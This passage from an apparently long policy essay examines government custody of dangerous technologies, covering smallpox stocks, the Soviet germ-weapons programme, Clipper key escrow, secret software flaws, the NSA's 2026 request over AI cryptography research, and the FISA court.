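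The split left the more dangerous half of the old Commission's work, making nuclear weapons, with weaker oversight. Civilian reactors got a regulator with no duty to promote them, but the department that ran the weapons plants also judged their safety. In 1988 Congress added an outside safety board for those plants, which could recommend changes but not order them.

Even the civilian half of the settlement is now in dispute. In August 2025 three House Democrats wrote to the energy secretary that President Trump's Executive Order 14301 attempts "to undermine the independence of NRC" and involves the Department of Energy in matters that the law reserves for the NRC, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). On 14 July 2026 a House subcommittee approved six nuclear bills, most meant to speed up licensing. Daily Energy Insider's *House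 Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that one bill would make the Department of Energy publish its decisions to authorise reactors, and that Democrats tied their support for the package to the NRC's independence.

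## Smallpox stocks and secret germ weapons

Smallpox is a more direct test than the atomic bomb of the claim that someone must hold a dangerous technology. The smallpox virus, variola, infects only people. When the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980, the virus survived only in laboratories, and governments could have destroyed all of it. Two governments kept it instead, and one of them was secretly developing it as a weapon.

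### Two authorised laboratories

According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus in 1975. In 1978 it infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. She was the last person known to have died of the disease. WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their samples or give them up, and by the end of 1983 the only known stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) records that Russia moved its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a virology centre at Koltsovo in Siberia, before VECTOR became WHO's designated centre. Atlanta then had about 450 samples and Koltsovo had 120.

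Reducing the number of smallpox holders seems to have worked. Nobody is known to have caught the disease since 1978, and two sites are much easier to guard than 75. But most of the benefit came from governments and universities giving up the virus, which does not show that the last two holders needed to keep it.

Under a 2007 Assembly resolution, WHO must inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection of the CDC laboratory in Atlanta in May 2017. The inspectors followed a protocol that both laboratories had agreed to, and two people from Koltsovo observed. CDC let two inspectors into the long-term storage area. The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the inspectors could enter areas that are normally hard to access, but the only work with the virus they saw was archived video of one transfer of material. The laboratory passed, though WHO requested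 some improvements, such as having trainers sign the training records, and asked for an action plan within 30 days. WHO stated that responsibility for the virus remained with CDC, and it has no power to close either laboratory.

WHO also depends on what the laboratories choose to tell it. In September 2019 an explosion and fire damaged part of VECTOR. Managers assured WHO that the smallpox repository was unaffected, and WHO saw no need for a special inspection, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened after an explosion at a Russian disease research lab* (2019). WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic. The managers may well have been right about the explosion, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that when a VECTOR researcher died in 2004 after pricking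 herself with an Ebola-contaminated needle, the centre took days to tell WHO. CDC has had lapses too, and in 2014 it admitted five incidents of improperly sending dangerous pathogens to other laboratories.

The most recent inspections took place at Koltsovo in November 2025 and in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. The United States had left WHO on 22 January (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), so the inspectors were in Atlanta with the consent of a non-member government.

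### Why the virus still exists

WHO's expert committee on smallpox-like viruses usually voted to destroy the stocks. In 1994 its members unanimously supported destruction, and most wanted it done in June 1996. The World Health Assembly postponed it until June 1999. In January 1999 five of the committee's nine members still favoured immediate destruction, two wanted to wait for a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The Assembly postponed destruction again, and in 2002 it authorised "further, temporary, retention", in the words of WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002). In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date.

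The World Health Assembly's current position is more favourable to keeping the smallpox stocks. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the 2024 Assembly endorsed continuing to keep them for research, with another review in 2029 or sooner.

The reasons for delay have changed. In the 1980s and early 1990s scientists wanted to map the virus's genome before destroying it. Then they wanted drugs and better vaccines. In 1995 civilian advisers to the American government supported eventual destruction but recommended three to five years of research first. They argued that if the government could not make the work a priority in that time, this would show that neither the research nor the virus was needed.

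American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first smallpox drug, in July 2018. That autumn, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of the advisory committee thought that vaccine development no longer needed live virus beyond studies already approved. Members were split over whether diagnostic tests needed it, and most still wanted it for developing a second drug that worked differently. By 2023 the committee was again calling access to live virus essential. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2024) reports that a newer Russian drug works in much the same way as tecovirimat, and that resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in a few patients who took it for a long time against mpox, a related disease. These are real medical reasons to keep the virus, and mpox patients have benefited from smallpox research. But there will always be another drug worth developing, so keeping the stocks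 for drug development may mean never destroying them.

Synthetic biology has complicated the argument for both sides. In 2016 the committee learned that scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, had already cited the possibility of recreating smallpox as a reason to keep it for study. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, published the same year, accepted that scientists could recreate the virus but still favoured destroying it, partly because any new case would then be evidence of a deliberate act. If a laboratory can rebuild the virus, destroying the samples removes less of the danger, but researchers also lose less. Scientists had already sequenced whole strains by 1996, partly so that they could destroy the originals without losing the information.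 The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* wrongly claims that nobody had done so, and that destruction that year would therefore have prevented the problem.

At the 2014 Assembly, the strongest opponents of destroying the virus were the two governments that hold it, Russia and the United States, according to Third World Network. Other countries can vote against them but cannot make them comply. Their custody of the virus began as a temporary arrangement and has now lasted more than forty years, which should worry anyone who proposes giving a government temporary control of a dangerous technology.

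The American advisers of 1995 also favored delay because of evidence that someone might use unregistered smallpox stocks as a weapon. Much of the fear of such an attack came from the Soviet Union's own conduct.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of its three official depositaries. Soon afterwards, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, to extend the army's existing weapons work. At its height the whole effort employed about 60,000 people, making it the largest known germ-weapons programme.

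Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, gave the most detailed account. He said that the plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was designed to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation, and that the military kept some 20 tonnes of smallpox agent. Historians have not been able to confirm all his figures, but other defectors and Russian officials confirmed that the programme existed.

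VECTOR was one of Biopreparat's laboratories. According to Alibek, its scientists worked on mass-producing smallpox in the late 1980s, when the Moscow institute was the only Soviet laboratory authorised to hold the virus. WHO had reduced the number of known holders to two, but one of those two governments was growing the virus elsewhere, and inspectors could not have discovered this by checking the Moscow freezers.

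Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before there was any treaty. That shows a government can give up such weapons without first being sure that its rivals will do the same. But Soviet officials had no way to check that he had ended it, and many did not believe he had.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

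In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies blamed a military laboratory in the city, known as Compound 19. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed every death to the intestinal form of the disease, which people get by eating infected meat. Wade (1994) recalls in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons for decades, called the account "plausible".

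Meselson kept asking to visit, and his team finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, read gravestones, and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They listed 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. The true death toll may be higher, since *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that some witnesses put it at about 105.

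The team then worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Bad meat would be unlikely to infect people along a straight line.

Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the release probably happened between those dates. Records from the city's airport showed that during that period the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and that it came from that direction in less than 2% of readings for the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres from the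 laboratory.

This is strong evidence because the patients, the animals and the weather independently point to the same place and day. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. But the wind pattern does not show what the laboratory was doing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from research the treaty allowed. American intelligence had estimated about ten kilograms. *Epidemiological indicators* attributes the leak to workers who removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it.

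More people probably died because of the cover story. Health workers put up posters about uninspected meat, burned meat at roadblocks and gave antibiotics to patients' households. From mid-April, they also vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But new cases kept appearing until the middle of May. If the military had admitted on 2 April that spores were in the air, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind before they fell ill.

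Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Russia also acknowledged to the United Nations that year that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. The state had hidden it from its own citizens and other governments for twenty years after signing the treaty.

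American intelligence had been right about the laboratory, which supports the epistemic case. But outsiders had little reason to rely on it, because in the same period the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain", and Meselson and others showed that the samples were bee droppings. People without access to the secret evidence could not have known which accusation to believe.

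### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Each party therefore had to trust the others to comply, and the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, did not comply.

Inspection would be difficult in any case, because the treaty allows states to keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* recounts that the vaccine health workers used in Sverdlovsk came from a strain called STI, which a Soviet institute had developed in the 1930s. The institute's work later protected both soldiers and civilians. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines has to grow anthrax, in fermenters much like those in a weapons plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had foreseen the same problem with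 reactors.

Governments negotiated over a verification protocol for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The draft may have been weak, but they had nothing comparable to replace it. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department continues to assess that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

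### The anthrax letters and the forgotten vials

Two months after the United States rejected the protocol, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, and in 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. It then concluded that Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

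Ivins's guilt is probable but unproven. The FBI relied partly on genetic markers that linked the letters to a flask of spores in his charge. In February 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The markers were consistent with the flask being the source, but the committee thought the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The FBI answered that its case also rested on evidence from ordinary detective work, including Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his emails.

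If the FBI is right, the deadliest germ attack in modern American history came from a programme meant to defend against such attacks. Ivins had a security clearance and a legitimate reason to work with the spores, and he could do so alone at night. Nuclear weapons crews had worked under a two-person rule for decades, but the anthrax had no comparable safeguard.

The smallpox failure was less sinister. In the summer of 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. For three decades the United States had told the world, and believed, that its whole stock was in Atlanta. Tests in Atlanta found live virus in six of the vials, and CDC destroyed them all in front of WHO witnesses. Nobody caught smallpox, but WHO's inspections in Atlanta could never have found samples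 that the American government had forgotten in Maryland.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Defenders of government custody can reply that private groups have been far less successful at making germ weapons. Their best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with a great deal of money and thousands of followers, including trained scientists. In the early 1990s its members tried to spread botulinum toxin, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the group had grown a harmless vaccine strain. It did more damage with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

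Aum's failures show that money and determination were not enough to make a germ weapon in the 1990s. They are a good reason to keep dangerous strains away from private groups and to police those who look for them, but they do not show that a government should keep such strains itself. If the FBI's account of the letters is correct, one government employee succeeded where Aum failed because the government had given him training, equipment and a virulent strain.

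Private groups may also be catching up with governments. The team that built horsepox was small, worked at a Canadian university and ordered the DNA by mail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if biotechnology ever made mass killing easy enough, only policing everyone could prevent it. Even police with that much power would not need stocks of smallpox.

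## Encryption keys and code weaknesses in government hands

Guards can lock up a warhead or a vial of virus and count it every year, but an encryption key or the details of a software weakness are information, which a thief can copy without the holder noticing. The American government has tried to hold both kinds of information. In 1993 it asked the public to let it keep copies of the keys that encrypted their phone calls, and the public refused. It has never needed permission to collect software weaknesses, because its own staff find them or buy them.

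### How the Clipper chip worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s it was becoming cheap enough for ordinary telephones, and police feared that their wiretaps would soon pick up only noise. On 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a microcircuit for voluntary use that would scramble calls but give investigators a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had developed the idea.

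The method was key escrow, in which someone other than the people talking keeps a copy of the key. A contractor in Torrance, California, programmed each chip with a serial number and its own 80-bit key. The key combined two random 80-bit numbers, and two federal agencies each kept one. The government's method left a thief who had one number with all 2⁸⁰ possible keys to try, about a trillion trillion. If the contractor had instead cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 2⁴⁰ possibilities left, about a trillion, which a computer could feasibly try.

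At the start of a call, the chip encrypted that call's temporary key with its own permanent key and sent out the result with its serial number. Investigators with a wiretap order used a special decoder to read the serial number, then had to write to both agencies. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the request had to name the people and agency involved, give the serial number, and certify the wiretap's legal authority and duration. A lawyer on the case also had to assure the agencies that the wiretap was valid. Each agency then sent its half of the permanent key. The decoder combined the halves and could unscramble calls from that chip until the wiretap order ran out.

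### Two agencies under one president

Janet Reno, the attorney general, named the two agencies in February 1994. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a computing division of the Treasury. Splitting the key between them gave real protection against a bribed clerk or a hacker, who would have needed access to both. It gave much less protection against an administration that wanted to misuse the keys, because both agencies answered to the president. Both also had a stake in the scheme. NIST had helped to produce it, and the Treasury then included the Secret Service and the Customs Service, which investigated crimes themselves.

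The Justice Department was to monitor compliance, although its own FBI would probably hold the decoders. A mailing-list post, *DOJ procedures relating to Clipper Chips and key escrow* (1994), pointed out a clause in the department's rules under which violations "shall not provide the basis for any motion to suppress" lawfully acquired evidence. A judge still had to authorise the wiretap, but if the agencies then handed over keys improperly, the person being wiretapped could not use that to keep the recording out of court.

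The two officers who turn keys in a missile control centre have the same limitation, since they can stop each other but not the president. Giving half of each encryption key to a court or another independent body would have been a stronger check. The administration saw some merit in this idea. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that officials were considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative escrow agents, but were not reconsidering the programme itself.

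The public also had to trust the encryption method, which the government kept classified. At the White House's invitation, five outside cryptographers examined it in confidence and reported in July 1993 that they had found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the design of the escrow system.

### Why the public refused

Only two of the 320 comments the government received on the proposed standard supported it. In a 1994 poll for TIME and CNN, about 80% of Americans opposed the chip. In a press release, *Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, accused the White House of pursuing Cold War security interests. Foreign customers objected that the American government would hold their keys. NIST conceded that the market depended on whom buyers saw as a threat,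 and expected that the foreign governments most likely to buy the chip would be those that did not see the United States as their main threat. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government was the main customer.

The Clipper chip needed willing users, so the public could veto it by not buying it, an option nobody had with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The administration had not promised that the public would always have this veto. When asked whether it might restrict stronger encryption if the scheme failed, the White House called that a fundamental policy question for a later review. It was not proposing to prohibit encryption outright, but it would not affirm that every American had a right to an unbreakable commercial product.

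The government's case also left out an option. It compared Clipper with weak encryption that left everyone exposed and with unbreakable encryption used by criminals, but not with letting people hold their own keys while investigators looked for evidence in other ways. NIST argued correctly that good encryption without escrow would harm lawful surveillance, but this did not show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

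Congress had authorised $800,000 for the National Research Council, an independent advisory body, to study the question, but the administration went ahead without waiting for the results. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) disagreed with the administration on most points. The committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, even allowing for the harm to police and intelligence work. It recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government gradually relax export controls. It thought the government should try escrow for its own communications but not push an unproven system on everyone else. It also wanted police to get more technical help with encryption.

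Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and heard classified briefings. They concluded that the secret details were not central to the policy argument, and that the public could debate it sensibly without them. Here, people from outside the government saw the secret material, and it did not settle the matter in the government's favour. Arguments that the government should have control because it knows more than the public usually lack this kind of evidence.

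Officials kept seeking access to encryption keys. In the U.S. Senate's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1998), a senator complained that the administration and the FBI had moved from supporting compulsory key recovery, a relative of escrow, to approaches that would make key recovery a practical necessity. The government gave up most of its export controls on commercial encryption in January 2000.

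### What the refusal cost

Police argue that some crimes go unsolved because investigators with a valid warrant can't read the evidence. According to the federal courts' yearly count of wiretaps, encryption first defeated investigators in 2012, in four wiretaps. In 2017 it did so in more than a hundred, out of about 3,800. These figures understate the problem because they leave out locked phones, and because investigators may not seek wiretaps they expect to be useless. The Manhattan district attorney's office reported in 2015 that it had been unable to search about 111 iPhones over roughly a year, in cases that included murder and the sexual abuse of children.

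Outsiders have had trouble finding out how much encryption hinders investigations overall. The FBI said for months that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. In May 2018 it admitted that it had counted some phones more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That would still be a lot of phones, but the FBI was the only source for the figure it used to justify its request for new powers.

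The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Blaze. It argued that it is much harder to build a secure system with police access than one without. Modern messaging software often creates a new key for each exchange and deletes it afterwards, so someone who steals a device today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed police access would require someone to keep those keys or copies of them, and whoever held them would become a target for hostile intelligence services. It would also make the software more complex, and therefore more likely to have security flaws. Finally, the paper asked which governments would get access, since a company that gave it to the United States would find it hard to refuse China.

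Later attacks support the point about targets. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. An official at the government's cybersecurity agency then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. In 2020 Russian hackers read email at the Treasury and at part of the Commerce Department, the two departments that would have held the Clipper keys. The keys would presumably have been better protected than email, so this breach does not prove that the hackers would have got them, but it does make it hard to assume that the keys would have been safe there.

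Refusing to create a central store of encryption keys probably meant fewer convictions, but it also meant the country had no such database for several foreign governments to spend decades trying to steal. That benefit is harder to measure than the lost convictions because there is no record of thefts that were prevented.

A British order to Apple raised the question of which governments should get access. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered the company to provide a way into cloud backups encrypted with keys that Apple did not hold. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. British law required an independent judicial commissioner to approve it, which is a better check than Clipper had, but also forbade Apple to tell anyone. After the *Washington Post* revealed the order, Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than weaken it, and challenged the order before a tribunal. The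 American government, which had once wanted copies of everyone's telephone keys, objected to an ally getting into Americans' backups. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported that October that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to the data of British users.

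### Keeping flaws secret

A government can also get into computers through mistakes in their software. When the NSA finds a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, it can report the flaw so it can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Fixing the flaw protects everyone who runs the software, including the NSA's targets.

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest in the flaw say which option they prefer. They are supposed to consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do with it and how valuable the flaw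 is for intelligence. If they disagree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, decides by majority vote.

This is better than leaving the decision to the NSA, because some of the voters are responsible for protecting computers. But all of them belong to the executive branch, as both Clipper escrow agents did. Outsiders also learn very little about the results. In its first published count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it had kept secret.

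Keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often others do. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws in browsers and phones and put the annual rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% using RAND's estimate and at least 55% using the estimate in *Taking Stock*. Neither estimate includes the chance that someone steals the flaw from whoever is keeping it.

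The NSA's best-known software exploit, EternalBlue, became public through theft. It was a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows, and former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to release them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled some 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. The next month Russia's military used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about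 $10 billion.

In the NSA's defence, Microsoft had issued a fix in March, reportedly after the agency warned it of the theft. The affected hospitals had not installed the fix or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it automatically. The NSA may also have gathered important intelligence with the tool in those five years, though outsiders can't judge its value. But the agency gave the warning only after it had lost control of the flaw, so users had two months to protect themselves when they could have had years.

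### The NSA's request in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. No working system depended on HAWK, so publishing the attack was an easy decision.

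While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, and that the NSA did not immediately respond when a news agency asked about it. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the NSA wanted any further work limited to tightly defined teams coordinating closely with it.

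On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call. The Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. However, the NSA and two other government offices saw no immediate and widespread threat.

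In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they defended testing models for this ability before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing research, and cited an article by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award.

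Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports coordination with the security agencies and care over what to disclose, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument does not depend on who makes it, although she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the AI companies have an obvious interest in continuing their research.

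A pause is useful if it keeps a discovery from adversaries until people have upgraded. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Pausing could protect a great deal of traffic if foreign laboratories are two years behind, but if they are two months behind, it would mostly deprive defenders of warning. The risk of theft also counts in the NSA's favour. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, which the companies guard themselves. But the leak of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit suggests that NSA custody would not remove that risk.

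The NSA can exploit weaknesses in widely used encryption, but those weaknesses also endanger Americans, and the agency's record on choosing between fixing and exploiting them is mixed. In the 1970s it helped adjust the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and some outsiders suspected it might have planted a weakness. Academics later discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the adjusted design resisted it, because the designers had already known about the method and kept it secret. But the agency had also pressed for a short key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had inserted a backdoor into a standard for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew its support for that method the following year.

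The arrangement the NSA reportedly wanted would let it learn of each new weakness before almost anyone who could fix it. The companies consult the government about what to disclose and when, but their statement does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or any other outside body with a say in the decision.

Anthropic did use outside reviewers for a separate set of theoretical results, sharing drafts with independent cryptographers and the government before publishing on 30 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a group of more than twenty cryptographers, who judged that those attacks fell far short of breaking the current standards. It also quotes Elliot Glazer, who complained that weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, is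 more sympathetic to waiting, and points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any real system. The public has less evidence about the weaknesses that remain secret. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common form of the older encryption, which suggests that they also found the discovery credible.

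In the most recent account, dated 6 December, VandeHei writes that at least three companies, including Google, had told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though none had done so. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government's approach looks smart and proactive, and writes separately that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. Companies and customers outside these talks cannot contest unpublished rules, whereas Clipper's opponents could read the release procedures and decline to buy the chip.

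## Secret surveillance and the court meant to check it

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated how American intelligence agencies had used their secret powers, and found that for decades almost nobody outside the agencies had checked. Congress responded by creating a court and two permanent committees to watch them. Unlike the officials who would have held the Clipper keys, these judges and legislators did not work for the president. Their record is therefore a good test of whether checks inside a government can make it trustworthy with a power the public cannot see.

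### What the Church Committee found

From 1945 to 1975, the companies that carried international telegrams gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most of them without a warrant. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 a month to read. The agency also kept watch lists of Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War, and searched intercepted messages for their names. The CIA opened more than 200,000 letters that passed through New York. The FBI secretly worked to disrupt political groups it disliked. It bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to make him kill himself.

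Most of these programmes began by targeting a plausible danger, such as Soviet spies, and then spread to people who posed none. The committee also found that the agencies had given presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, political information about their critics. Elections replaced the president several times without ending the abuses, because voters did not know about them. This counts against the political case for government control, at least where the government can keep its conduct secret.

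### A court that hears one side

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get one, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The chief justice chooses the court's judges, now eleven, from the ordinary federal courts, where they have life tenure. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's lawyers.

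Ordinary judges also hear only one side when police ask for a search warrant, since warning a suspect would defeat the purpose. But a defendant can challenge the warrant later at trial, whereas most targets of intelligence surveillance are never tried.

From 1979 to 2012 the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. These figures understate the court's scrutiny because they leave out applications that the judges made the government rewrite. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told Congress in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court reviewed them. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes a more recent example. In February 2025 the court refused a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's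 rules for handling Americans' information were too loose. It approved the plan in April, after the agencies had tightened those rules.

### Every phone call in the country

The court did much worse when it had to interpret a law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. In May 2006 the government asked for records of the numbers, times and durations of nearly all domestic phone calls, but not what people said. Its lawyers argued that the whole collection was relevant because some small part of it, which nobody could identify in advance, might help to find a terrorist.

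A judge accepted this, and more than a dozen others renewed the orders over the next seven years. None of them wrote an opinion explaining how the law allowed the programme until August 2013, after the programme had become public. Nobody in the courtroom had the job of pointing out that this reading of "relevant" excluded almost nothing.

The court set rules for using the records but depended on the NSA to report whether the agency was following them. Analysts were supposed to search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Walton wrote that the agency had broken the rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". He imposed tighter limits for several months, and then the court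 restored the NSA's normal access.

The congressional committees knew about the programme but could not discuss it in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The leak let people outside the government challenge the programme. That February, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had collected their communications. The leaked order covered business customers of the phone company Verizon, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which could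 now sue.

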